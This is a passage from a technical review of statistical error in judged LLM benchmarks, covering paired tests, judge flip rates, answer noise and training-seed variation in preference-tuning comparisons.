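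The paired version uses the covariance, which is the share of prompts that both models win minus the product of their win rates, or $220/805 - 0.405 \times 0.379 = 0.120$. The correlation is 0.50. Subtracting twice the covariance roughly halves the variance, from 0.476 to 0.237, and the standard error falls to 1.7 points. The interval is now narrower, from −0.8 to 6.0 points, but still contains zero.

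A quicker route gives the same answer. $D_i$ is 1 on the 106 prompts that only A wins, −1 on the 85 that only B wins, and 0 on the other 614. With $b = 106$ and $c = 85$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \frac{b+c}{N} - \left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2$$

so the error depends almost entirely on how often the verdicts differ.

McNemar's test uses only those 191 prompts. If the models are equally good against the reference, each of these prompts is as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. The exact test asks how often 191 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 106 to 85:

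$$p = 2\sum_{k=106}^{191} \binom{191}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{191} \approx 0.15$$

Equally good models would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time, so these verdicts are weak evidence that A is better. The approximate version of the test divides $b - c$ by $\sqrt{b+c}$, which gives $21/13.8 = 1.52$ standard errors and $p = 0.13$.

Now suppose the verdicts differ on only 99 prompts, with 60 going to A and 39 to B. Both win rates and the 2.6-point gap stay the same, but the correlation rises to 0.74, the paired standard error falls to 1.2 points, and the exact test gives $p = 0.04$.

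The exact and approximate tests rarely disagree in ways that matter, and a claim that depends on which one is used is weak either way. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, both gave false alarms at close to the intended 5% rate. With differences chosen so that a test should detect them 80% of the time, the exact test typically detected them 76% of the time and the approximate test 79%. The tests disagreed at the 5% level about Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings. The gap was 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with $p = 0.054$ from the exact test and $p = 0.049$ from the approximate one.

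McNemar's test is the sign test applied to wins and losses. The sign test also works for scores with more levels, such as AlpacaEval 2's probabilities. It counts the prompts on which each model scores higher and ignores exact ties. But it treats 0.52 against 0.50 the same as 0.95 against 0.05, so it tests which model scores higher more often, and that may not be the model with the higher average. The paired standard error of the $D_i$ is better for claims about average scores, as is a paired bootstrap, which keeps both models' scores for each prompt together when it resamples. Kotawala recommends the bootstrap for graded scores.

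### Why overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equal

In both versions of the worked example, A's own 95% interval runs from 37.1% to 43.9% and B's from 34.5% to 41.2%. The exact test finds a significant difference in the second version, even though the intervals overlap so much that many readers would conclude that the models are tied.

If two models' win rates have equal standard errors, their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap only when the gap between the win rates exceeds 3.9 standard errors. A paired test requires a gap of $1.96\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ standard errors, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' scores on the same prompts. This is 2.0 standard errors at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.2 at 0.8. Treating models as equal because their intervals overlap therefore misses many real differences. A non-significant paired test doesn't show that the models are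 equal either. The results in the first version of the example are compatible with anything from B leading by 0.8 points to A leading by 6.0.

Shorter error bars cause the opposite mistake. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post, warns that many laboratories draw bars extending one standard error either side of the score, and that readers then take a gap between two bars as proof of a real difference. Two such bars separate when the scores differ by 2 standard errors, which gives $p = 0.16$ if the verdicts are independent.

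No choice of error bar length works for every pair of models in a table, because each pair has its own correlation, and 20 models form 190 pairs. In the MMLU-Pro ranking, the first and second models were 1.2 points apart with a correlation of 0.92, and the fifth and sixth were 1.9 points apart with a correlation of 0.45. Kotawala's figures imply that the smaller gap was more than 7 paired standard errors and the larger one about 4, before any adjustment for subjects. The project site *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* therefore lists a standard error for differences next to the one for single scores on each benchmark.

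### Common reference or direct contest

In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the judge compares each model's answers with the same reference answers, and a paper comparing models A and B subtracts their scores. The judge can instead compare A's answer directly with B's on every prompt. A's win rate then estimates the quantity of interest, 50% means the models are equal, and the standard error is the usual one for a single win rate.

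For a leaderboard, comparing each model with a common reference is much cheaper than comparing every pair directly. Twenty models need 20 sets of verdicts with a common reference and 190 with direct comparisons. At the $20 per evaluation that Li and colleagues give for Arena-Hard, the totals are $400 and $3,800. *AlpacaEval* also publishes the verdict on every prompt for the models on its leaderboard, so anyone can run a paired test on two of them without paying a judge. Its developers did this with the first version of the benchmark, and 150 prompts were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs. However, those models differed widely, with GPT-4 winning 95% of its comparisons with the reference and Alpaca-7B winning 26%.

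The indirect design loses information when both models beat the reference on a prompt, or both lose to it. In the worked example, neither model beats the reference on 394 prompts. A's answer to any of these may be far better than B's, but both are scored as losses. More information is lost when the reference is much stronger or much weaker than the tested models.

A simple model gives an idea of the size. Suppose that answer quality varies independently from answer to answer, with the same normal spread for A, B and the reference, and that the judge always picks the better of two answers. Let A be good enough to win 55% of direct contests with B. On 805 prompts, the two designs then give roughly these results:

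| Design | Expected gap | Verdicts that differ | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference that both models beat about 50% of the time | 5.0 points | 33% | 2.0 points | 2.5 |
| Reference that both beat about 20% of the time | 3.5 | 23% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Reference that both beat about 10% of the time | 2.2 | 14% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Direct contest | 5.0 above 50% | not applicable | 1.8 | 2.9 |

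When the reference is evenly matched with the two models, comparing them directly is as informative as comparing each with the reference on about a third more prompts. When the reference wins 90% of the time, matching the direct comparison takes nearly three times as many prompts. Graded verdicts reduce the information lost by using a reference. AlpacaEval 2 can score a narrow defeat 0.4 and a clear one 0.05, and Arena-Hard's judge distinguishes slight from strong preferences. Direct comparison also has a weakness that this statistical model leaves out. Two versions of one base model often write similar answers, and on such pairs GPT-4's choice often depended on which answer came first. Judging both orders then produces many ties.

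Both designs should pick the same winner if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that whenever A beats the reference and the reference beats B, A also beats B. Overall win rates can break this rule even if the judge follows it on every single prompt. Suppose that a prompt set has three equal parts, with these rankings:

| Third of the prompts | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
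| First | A | B | reference |
| Second | B | reference | A |
| Third | reference | A | B |

Against the reference, A wins on 33% of the prompts and B on 67%, so B appears far better. But when the two are compared directly, A beats B on the first and last thirds, or 67% of the prompts. Real cases will be less extreme, but adding prompts would not remove the disagreement, because both results are exact. The two comparisons measure different things, and the result of the indirect one can change with the reference.

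The statistical models behind the benchmarks hide such cycles. Arena-Hard's model gives each system a single strength, so it cannot represent a cycle. Dubois and colleagues use their length-control regression to predict the win rate between any two models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard from their results against GPT-4 Turbo alone. For each prompt, the regression gives each model a term and compares two models by the difference between their terms, so it cannot represent a cycle on any single prompt. A paper whose only claim is that one objective beats another would do better to report a direct comparison as well.

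### The standard error of a length-controlled win rate

Length control makes the error harder to calculate, because the published score is no longer an average of verdicts. Dubois and colleagues first estimate a difficulty $\gamma_i$ for each instruction from the verdicts on all models on the leaderboard. They hold these values fixed and fit three coefficients for each new model: an overall strength $\theta$ and a sensitivity to difficulty $\psi$, both relative to the baseline, and an effect of length. With the length term set to zero, the score is

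$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta + \psi\gamma_i)}}$$

The new model's verdicts enter this formula only through the fitted coefficients, so treating the 805 predictions as data and dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{805}$ would be a mistake. If $\psi$ were zero, all the predictions would be identical and this calculation would give a standard error of zero, although $\theta$ would still be uncertain.

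The standard error of a length-controlled win rate can be smaller or larger than that of the raw win rate. Adjusting for difficulty and length lowers it by explaining part of the variation in verdicts. But if a model almost always writes longer answers than the baseline, few examples have equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate, which raises the standard error. In an ordinary linear regression with one predictor, the variance of the prediction at zero is $1 + m^2/s^2$ times the variance at the predictor's mean, where $m$ is that mean and $s$ is the predictor's standard deviation. If $m = s$, the standard error is 41% higher at zero than at the mean. The regression for AlpacaEval 2 is logistic and slightly penalises large length effects, so the 41% is only approximate. The penalty limits the standard error somewhat but adds a small bias.

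The standard error that the software prints does not include any of this. The *AlpacaEval* documentation defines it as the standard error of the preferences averaged over instructions, with $N-1$ in the denominator of the variance, so it is the error of the raw win rate. The 1.4 that Meng and colleagues report for SimPO and DPO therefore most likely applies to the raw scores, not the length-controlled ones.

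A paired bootstrap can estimate the missing standard error. Each round draws 805 prompts with replacement, uses the same list for both models, refits both regressions and records the difference between the two length-controlled win rates. The standard deviation of these differences estimates the standard error. Analysts who tune the regression by cross-validation, which checks a fit on held-out data, should keep repeated copies of a prompt together. Otherwise copies of the same prompt end up in both the fitting and held-out data, which makes the check too easy. Holding $\gamma_i$ fixed is a reasonable shortcut, since more than 120 models contributed to those estimates and both tested models share them.

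### What two published averages allow a reader to conclude

Many papers print two win rates and nothing else. For plain wins and losses, the averages still limit how often the verdicts can differ. If A has the higher win rate, the share of prompts with different verdicts cannot be smaller than $p_A - p_B$, which happens when A wins every prompt that B wins. It is largest when the models win on the same prompts as rarely as possible. As long as the two win rates add up to no more than 100%, the paired standard error satisfies

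$$\sqrt{\frac{(p_A - p_B) - (p_A - p_B)^2}{N}} \;\le\; \mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{(p_A + p_B) - (p_A - p_B)^2}{N}}$$

Kotawala states the same limits as a range of possible correlations. For win rates of 40.5% and 37.9% on 805 prompts, the correlation must lie between −0.64 and 0.95, and the standard error between 0.6 and 3.1 points. Negative correlations are unlikely for two models tuned from the same starting point, so the unpaired value of 2.4 points is a sensible upper limit on the standard error. With that limit, the 2.6-point gap could be from 1.1 to 4.6 standard errors.

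These limits are enough to judge very small and very large gaps. A gap of five prompts or fewer, which is up to 0.6 points on 805 prompts or 1.0 point on 500, can never be significant in the exact test, because even a 5–0 split gives $p = 0.06$. A gap above 4.9 points on 805 prompts, or 6.2 on 500, is significant for any correlation of zero or more. For gaps between these values, the averages alone are not enough to determine significance.

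Graded scores allow a wider range of paired standard errors, because one model could in principle outscore the other by the same small amount on every prompt, leaving no variation in the difference. The paired standard error then lies between $|\mathrm{SE}_A - \mathrm{SE}_B|$ and $\mathrm{SE}_A + \mathrm{SE}_B$. The published standard error is 1.4 points for both SimPO and DPO, so the paired standard error is between 0 and 2.8 points, or between 0 and 2.0 if the correlation between their verdicts is not negative. Their raw gap of 2.6 points is significant only if that correlation exceeds about 0.55.

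## Randomness in the answers and in the judge's verdicts

A published win rate is usually based on one sampled answer and one verdict per prompt. The standard errors calculated so far include the randomness of both, but we have to separate the two sources to know how much sampling more answers or verdicts per prompt would shrink those errors.

### Splitting the variance into three parts

Let $V$ be the verdict on answer $a$ to prompt $x$. The law of total variance divides its variance into a prompt part, an answer part and a verdict part:

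$$\operatorname{Var}(V) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[V \mid x]\big)}_{\text{prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_a(\mathbb{E}[V \mid x,a])\big]}_{\text{answers}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,a}\big[\operatorname{Var}(V \mid x,a)\big]}_{\text{verdicts}}$$

The prompt part measures how much the model's chance of winning varies from prompt to prompt. The answer part measures how much that chance varies between answers the model might give to the same prompt. The verdict part measures how much the judge's verdict varies when it sees the same prompt and answers again.

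Suppose a model writes good answers 80% of the time on half of the prompts and 20% of the time on the other half. The judge awards a win to 97.5% of good answers and 2.5% of bad ones. The model then wins 78.5% of the time on the favourable prompts and 21.5% on the others. Both are 28.5 points from the average of 50%, so the prompt part of the variance is $0.285^2 = 0.081$. A good answer is 95 points more likely to win than a bad one, so the answer part is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.95^2 = 0.144$. The verdict part is $0.975 \times 0.025 = 0.024$. Before rounding, the three add up to 0.25, the variance of any win-or-loss verdict at a 50% win rate.

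With $N$ prompts, $K$ answers per prompt and $J$ verdicts per answer, the standard error of the average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{verdict}}}{KJ}\right)}$$

Measuring the prompt, answer and verdict parts of the variance separately takes at least two answers per prompt and two verdicts per answer. The sample variance of the repeated verdicts on each answer, averaged over answers, estimates the verdict part. To estimate the answer part, one averages the verdicts on each answer, takes the variance of these averages within each prompt, and subtracts the verdict part divided by $J$, the number of verdicts per answer. The subtraction is needed because the averages still contain some verdict noise. The prompt part needs the same kind of correction.

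Skipping the correction can make the estimate badly wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* tested a two-part version on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, with five sampled answers per problem. Without the correction, the estimated prompt part of the difference between two models was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems. Adding problems did not help because the leftover answer noise inflates the estimate by the same amount however many problems there are.

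### From flip rate to standard error

Repeated judging gives the verdict part directly. If the judge awards a win to a given answer with probability $q$, the variance of its verdict is $q(1-q)$. Two independent runs disagree if one returns a win and the other a loss, which happens with probability $2q(1-q)$. The variance is therefore half the chance of disagreement. Averaging over all prompts and answers keeps this ratio, so for a flip rate $f$

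$$\sigma^2_{\text{verdict}} = \frac{f}{2}$$

At a flip rate of 5%, randomness in the judge's verdicts contributes 0.025 to the variance, a tenth of the total of 0.25 at a 50% win rate. A perfectly consistent judge would shrink the standard error by about 5% ($\sqrt{0.225/0.25} = 0.949$), from 1.76 to 1.67 points on 805 prompts. At a flip rate of 13.6%, the verdicts contribute 0.068, and a perfectly consistent judge would shrink the standard error by 15%.

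Judge noise matters more for the difference between two models than for a single win rate. Pairing cancels the models' shared difficulty but not the judge's random errors, which are independent between the two models' answers. The verdict parts of the two models' variances add up to $f$, while the total variance of the difference falls as the models' verdicts become more correlated. The table shows how much the standard error would shrink without judge noise, for win rates near 50%.

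| Flip rate | One win rate | Difference, correlation 0.5 | Difference, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 29% |
| 9.7% | 10% | 22% | 83% |
| 13.6% | 15% | 32% | impossible |

The last entry is impossible because judge noise limits the correlation. At a 50% win rate, two models' verdicts cannot have a correlation above $1 - 2f$, which is 0.73 for a flip rate of 13.6%. The entry above it, 83%, is close to the same limit and would require almost no answer noise. For two similar models and a flip rate of 5%, a reduction of 10% to 30% is more realistic.

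### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

A judge can give different verdicts on the same input even with greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), because the scores it computes for the possible next tokens can vary slightly between requests.

One likely cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which a chip adds numbers.

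*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists two further causes from earlier work. Some large models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, known as experts, and other requests in the same batch can affect which ones. Providers also spread requests across different hardware versions. Ayyagari treats all three causes as hypotheses, because outside users can measure their combined effect but cannot observe what happens on the servers.

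A tiny change in the scores matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. But a judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict may write hundreds of tokens, and a near tie can occur at any of them. Once one token differs, everything after it can differ too, which may change the winner of a close comparison.

### Ten re-runs of four judges

Ayyagari had ten models answer the prompts of MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard once, at temperature zero, and stored the answers. Four judges then evaluated each stored answer ten times, also at temperature zero. The main judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other three were Claude models from Anthropic. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so each judge gave 50,000 verdicts on it.

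MT-Bench has no opponent model, so for that benchmark Ayyagari counted how often the lead between two models on a question changed from one re-run to another, including changes between a lead and a tie.

| Judge | Arena-Hard flip rate | AlpacaEval 2 flip rate | MT-Bench first-turn leads that change | Mean MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
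| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |

The flips come from a small share of the comparisons. Gemini changed its verdict at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those comparisons, two runs disagreed with each other about 40% of the time. If only one verdict in ten differed, 20% of pairs of runs would disagree, so the verdicts on many of these comparisons must be split nearly evenly.

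Half the flip rate is an upper limit on the variance from the judge's verdicts here, because Ayyagari also counts a change from a win to a tie as a flip. Such a change moves the score by half a point, so it contributes a quarter as much variance as a full reversal, because variance depends on the squared change.

These flips hardly affected the overall results. For every judge, the re-runs never changed whether a model won or lost overall against the reference, or which model came first. Rankings changed among models with nearly equal scores. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini gave Llama 4 Maverick a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B one of 39.3%, and the two swapped places in four of the ten re-runs. This is close to what the flip-rate formula predicts. A flip rate of 5.29% on 805 prompts adds a standard error of up to 0.6 points to each win rate and 0.8 to the difference, so a 0.3-point gap should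 reverse about 36% of the time.

More of the ranking changed between re-runs when the judge was noisier. With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the set of top three models on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of re-runs.

Ayyagari also used the bootstrap to compare judge noise with the error from the limited set of prompts. A ranking of ten models has nine pairs of neighbours, and a pair counted as unresolved if the higher model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the resampled results. Ayyagari resampled only the prompts, then only the judge's runs, and then both:

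| Benchmark | Prompts only | Judge's runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, four judges | 5 to 7 of 9 unresolved | 3 to 4 | 6 to 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, three judges | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Adding judge noise to prompt noise increased the number of unresolved pairs in only one of the seven combinations of judge and benchmark, and by only one pair. This fits the calculation above, since a 5% or 10% increase in the standard error seldom moves a pair across the 95% threshold. The exact counts depend on how close together these ten models are.

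Replacing the judge changed the rankings more than re-running it did. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 8 of the 45 model pairs in opposite orders. Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings that one would expect in advance, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's re-runs, but only eight held in every re-run of every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank itself above Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. That could be a preference for its own answers, but a length limit had also cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers.

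Several features of the study limit what it can say about published win rates:

- All four judges ran on Google's cloud platform, and none was a GPT-4 model of the kind that most preference-tuning papers use.
- Ayyagari did not block caching. If the platform sometimes returned a stored verdict, the true flip rates are higher, and Haiku's near-perfect consistency may partly reflect this.
- The reference answer always came first, so a preference for one position could shift every win rate.
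- Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform offered, and a larger one could make it either more or less stable.
- The judges returned a plain win, loss or tie. AlpacaEval 2's usual judge returns a probability, so a small numerical change on a close comparison moves the score slightly instead of flipping it.

The answers also stayed fixed throughout, so the flip rates contain no answer noise at all.

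### Fifty verdicts at the default temperature

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a much higher flip rate of 13.6%. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared a pair of answers on each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. The tasks covered ten categories, including writing, coding and ethics. The median flip rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight tasks.

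Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the majority. If 45 verdicts favour one answer and 5 the other, the flip rate is 10%, but two verdicts picked at random disagree about 18% of the time. The formula for the verdict part uses this chance of disagreement. With an average flip rate of 13.6%, the chance would be $2 \times 0.136 \times 0.864$, or 23.5%, if every task had the same flip rate, and 13.6% if every task were either unanimous or evenly split. The true figure probably lies between the two, which puts the verdict part between 0.068 and 0.118. Removing it would shrink the standard error of a 50% win rate by 15% to 27%.

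One likely reason for the higher rate is that the judges ran at a temperature of 1, OpenAI's default, so they sampled their verdicts. At a temperature of 0, the minority share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The lower shares correspond to a chance of disagreement of roughly 3% to 5% for GPT-4o-mini and 8% to 15% for GPT-4.1-mini, much closer to Ayyagari's results.

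Yagubyan also chose pairs of answers that were close in quality. When the judges scored the answers separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Ayyagari's pilot tests also suggest that verdicts flip more often when the answers are close. Haiku changed about 2.9% of its verdicts when it compared two Gemini models directly on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, but only 0.13% in the full study, where the opponent was the older GPT-4-0314. The full study also used a stricter verdict format, so closeness may not explain the whole difference. Direct contests between two versions of one base model are likely to have high flip rates too, because their answers are likely to be close in quality.

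Yagubyan presented the two answers in random order. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first will switch its choice when the order changes, and Yagubyan counts this as a flip even though the input was different. Part of the 13.6% flip rate therefore comes from position bias and would disappear if the order stayed the same.

Yagubyan also calculated how many verdicts are needed to settle a comparison. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of cases. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised this to about 90%, and 11 verdicts raised it to 95%. For the 15 least stable tasks, 15 verdicts were needed to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. These figures measure how consistently the judge agrees with its own majority, not whether it is right.

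A benchmark doesn't need to judge every comparison correctly, because some errors raise a model's win rate and others lower it, so many cancel. Yagubyan estimates that a 100-question benchmark would contain 13.6 incorrect outcomes per run and warns that this could reverse gaps of up to 10 points. With the verdict part calculated above, however, judge noise adds a standard error of 2.6 to 3.4 points to each model's win rate on 100 questions, and 3.7 to 4.9 points to the difference. It would reverse a true 10-point gap at most about 2% of the time, though it could easily reverse a 3-point gap.

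### Is MT-Bench scoring stable?

Two papers that propose new preference objectives disagree about how noisy the judge's scores are on MT-Bench. In *SGDPO*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a GPT judge evaluate the same answers twice and found the results fairly consistent on MT-Bench and notably more variable on AlpacaEval 2. In *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) noticed that MT-Bench scores barely differed between training methods and did not follow the trends on other benchmarks, which they suggest may come from "inherent randomness" in the scoring.

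Two runs are too few to estimate the size of the noise precisely. If the errors are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from one pair of runs has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. But larger studies support the view that the average MT-Bench score is stable. In Yagubyan's data, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points at a temperature of 1, which gives an average of 160 scores a standard error of 0.05. Gemini's scores in Ayyagari's study varied less, and the same calculation gives roughly 0.03. The error from having only 80 questions is larger, about 0.19 under the middle assumptions used earlier.

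Results on individual questions are less stable than the average. Gemini changed 5.39% of the first-turn leads and 7.54% of the second-turn leads. Ayyagari presented the second turns without the first turns they refer to. Reporting only the mean hides these changes.

AlpacaEval 2 may have looked worse to Zhu and colleagues because the two benchmarks use different units. A flip rate of about 5% adds an error of up to 0.6 percentage points to an AlpacaEval 2 win rate. That number is much larger than the 0.05-point error on MT-Bench, but the two errors are about equal as a share of each scale's range.

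Judge noise is also a poor explanation for the MT-Bench scores that Wang and colleagues reported. Random errors would spread the methods' scores apart, but most of their scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct lie between 8.1 and 8.3. Small true differences and scores near the top of the scale would produce that clustering. When they trained on a larger set of answer pairs, the DPO model's MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 7.2, while its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 41.2% to 43.3%. An error of 0.05 is far too small to explain a drop of a full point. The model probably got worse at something that MT-Bench measures, or some detail of the evaluation changed.

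### Sampled answers as a source of noise

*Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* separates prompt noise from answer noise on tests with correct answers. For the difference in score between two similar models, answer noise was usually larger. On MATH500, with about 1,000 sampled answers per problem, the standard error from answer noise was typically more than twice that from prompt noise.

Pairing explains much of this result, because it cancels most of the prompt variance between similar models. Their sampled answers are independent, so none of the answer variance cancels:

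$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[B \mid x]\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(A \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(B \mid x)\big]$$

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the unpaired standard error of a difference is about 6 points. Pairing reduces it to 4, and so does averaging many answers per problem. Doing both reduces it to between 1 and 2 points.

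The gain can be larger when the two models share a starting point, as preference-tuned models often do. One example compares two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Prompt noise was about a sixth of answer noise. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging results over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised it to 3.5.

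Ayyagari's conclusion that prompt sampling dominates is compatible with these findings because that study counted variation in the answers as part of the variation between prompts. Ayyagari stored one answer per model and prompt and reused it whenever the bootstrap drew that prompt, so an unusually good or bad answer counted as a property of the prompt. In the worked example at the start of this section, such a bootstrap would assign 0.081 + 0.144 = 0.226 of the variance to prompts, although almost two thirds of that amount comes from the answers. Ayyagari's result therefore shows that prompts and answers together contribute more variance than the judge, but not that prompts contribute more than answers.

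Lowering the temperature also moves variance from answer noise to prompt noise. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, answer noise was larger than prompt noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. At a low temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so a lucky or unlucky answer recurs in every run and counts as prompt noise. Greedy decoding on Arena-Hard therefore makes a score easier to reproduce but not much better as an estimate of performance on new prompts. A slightly different model, such as one trained with another seed, could write a different answer to the same prompt.

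It remains uncertain how much noise randomness in the answers adds to a judged win rate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* covers only tests that mark each answer right or wrong. Ayyagari, Yagubyan, and Zhu and colleagues all repeated the judging on fixed answers. A proper estimate would require sampling several answers per prompt from two preference-tuned models and having a judge evaluate each answer more than once.

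### What repetition can reduce

The worked example gives an idea of what different kinds of repetition achieve. For the difference between two models, assume that both have its answer and verdict parts, and that their chances of winning differ slightly from prompt to prompt, which adds a prompt part of 0.02. On 805 prompts, the standard errors are:

| Design | One win rate | Difference between two models |
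|---|---|---|
| One answer, one verdict | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |
| One answer, five verdicts | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Five answers, one verdict each | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Both designs with repetition use five verdicts per prompt. Judging one answer five times reduces only the verdict part, which was already small, while judging five different answers once each reduces both the answer and verdict parts. Neither design reduces the prompt part. Whether the money would be better spent on extra prompts depends on what answers and verdicts cost.

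Ayyagari recommends at least five re-runs of the judge for any published score. At a flip rate of 5%, this would shrink the standard error of a 50% win rate by only about 4%. The re-runs are still worth doing on a sample of prompts to measure the flip rate, which varied about fortyfold among the judges in Ayyagari's study.

For estimating a win rate, averaging repeated verdicts is usually better than taking a majority vote. Suppose the judge favours a model's answer with probability 0.6. A single verdict has a variance of 0.24, and the average of 11 verdicts has a variance of 0.022. The majority of 11 favours the answer 75% of the time, so its variance is 0.19, only slightly less than for a single verdict. Voting also changes what the score measures. A model with a 60% chance on every comparison would have an expected win rate of 75% with 11 votes and close to 100% with several hundred. Majority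 voting makes sense when the goal is to decide one particular pair of answers.

Repeating a judge's verdicts measures its biases more precisely but does not remove them. Averaging over judges from different families lets some of these biases cancel. Yagubyan's two judges favoured the same answer on only 22 of the 29 tasks, even though each judge's preference was the majority of 50 verdicts. The prompt's wording also matters. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, the majority changed in 5 of 20 cases, which more verdicts with the original wording would not have revealed.

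None of these methods removes a bias that all the judges share. On AlpacaEval 2, all three judges in Ayyagari's study ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5 in each of their ten re-runs. Opus's answers were 43% shorter on average. When Ayyagari compared the models only on prompts where each model's answer was about as long as the reference answer, the judges Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus.

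## Variation between training runs that differ only in random seed

Sampling more answers and collecting more verdicts improves the win-rate estimate for one checkpoint, but a claim about a method must also account for variation between training seeds. Most published measurements of this variation use two to four runs per method.

### What a seed changes

A seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws. When developers tune a model on a fixed set of preference pairs, the seed determines the order of the pairs, and therefore which pairs share a batch, the group of examples used for one update. Order matters because updates usually grow briefly and then shrink over the run, so the last pairs change the model's weights less than most others do. In DPO, pairs that the model already ranks correctly also have less effect on an update, and earlier pairs influence which ones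 those are.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes GAPO, an objective in which order has a more direct effect. For each batch, GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin between preferred and rejected answers. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink most, so a pair's weight depends on the other pairs in its batch.

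LoRA and dropout can each add randomness to training. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, some of which start from random values. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step. If developers train all the weights from a fixed checkpoint without dropout, the seed changes only the order of the data.

Online methods add randomness because the model generates its own training data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies online DPO, in which the model generates several answers to each prompt, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the DPO loss updates the model before it generates the next answers. A different random draw early in the run changes the model and therefore all the later training data.

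Seed studies hold much of the training pipeline fixed. Oh and colleagues used the same prompt pool and SFT starting model across seeds. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) started their DPO, SimPO and KTO runs from one fine-tuned adapter in *CaveBench*, a test of physical reasoning from images. These studies do not measure the variation that would come from repeating the SFT stage or collecting new preference pairs, so a laboratory that rebuilt the whole pipeline would probably see a wider spread.

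### Why more prompts do not remove it

Call a checkpoint's win rate over all prompts of some kind its true win rate, and let $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ be the standard deviation of true win rates across seeds. With one run per method and the same $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ for both, the standard error of the difference between the methods is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{method}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D)}{N} + 2\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}$$

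where $D$ is the difference between the two checkpoints' verdicts on a prompt. More prompts shrink only the first term. Training $S$ runs per method divides the second term by $S$. The table uses $\operatorname{Var}(D) = 0.237$, from the earlier worked example of two models on 805 prompts.

| True seed standard deviation | 805 prompts | 3,220 prompts | 80,500 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
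| 0 points | 1.7 points | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

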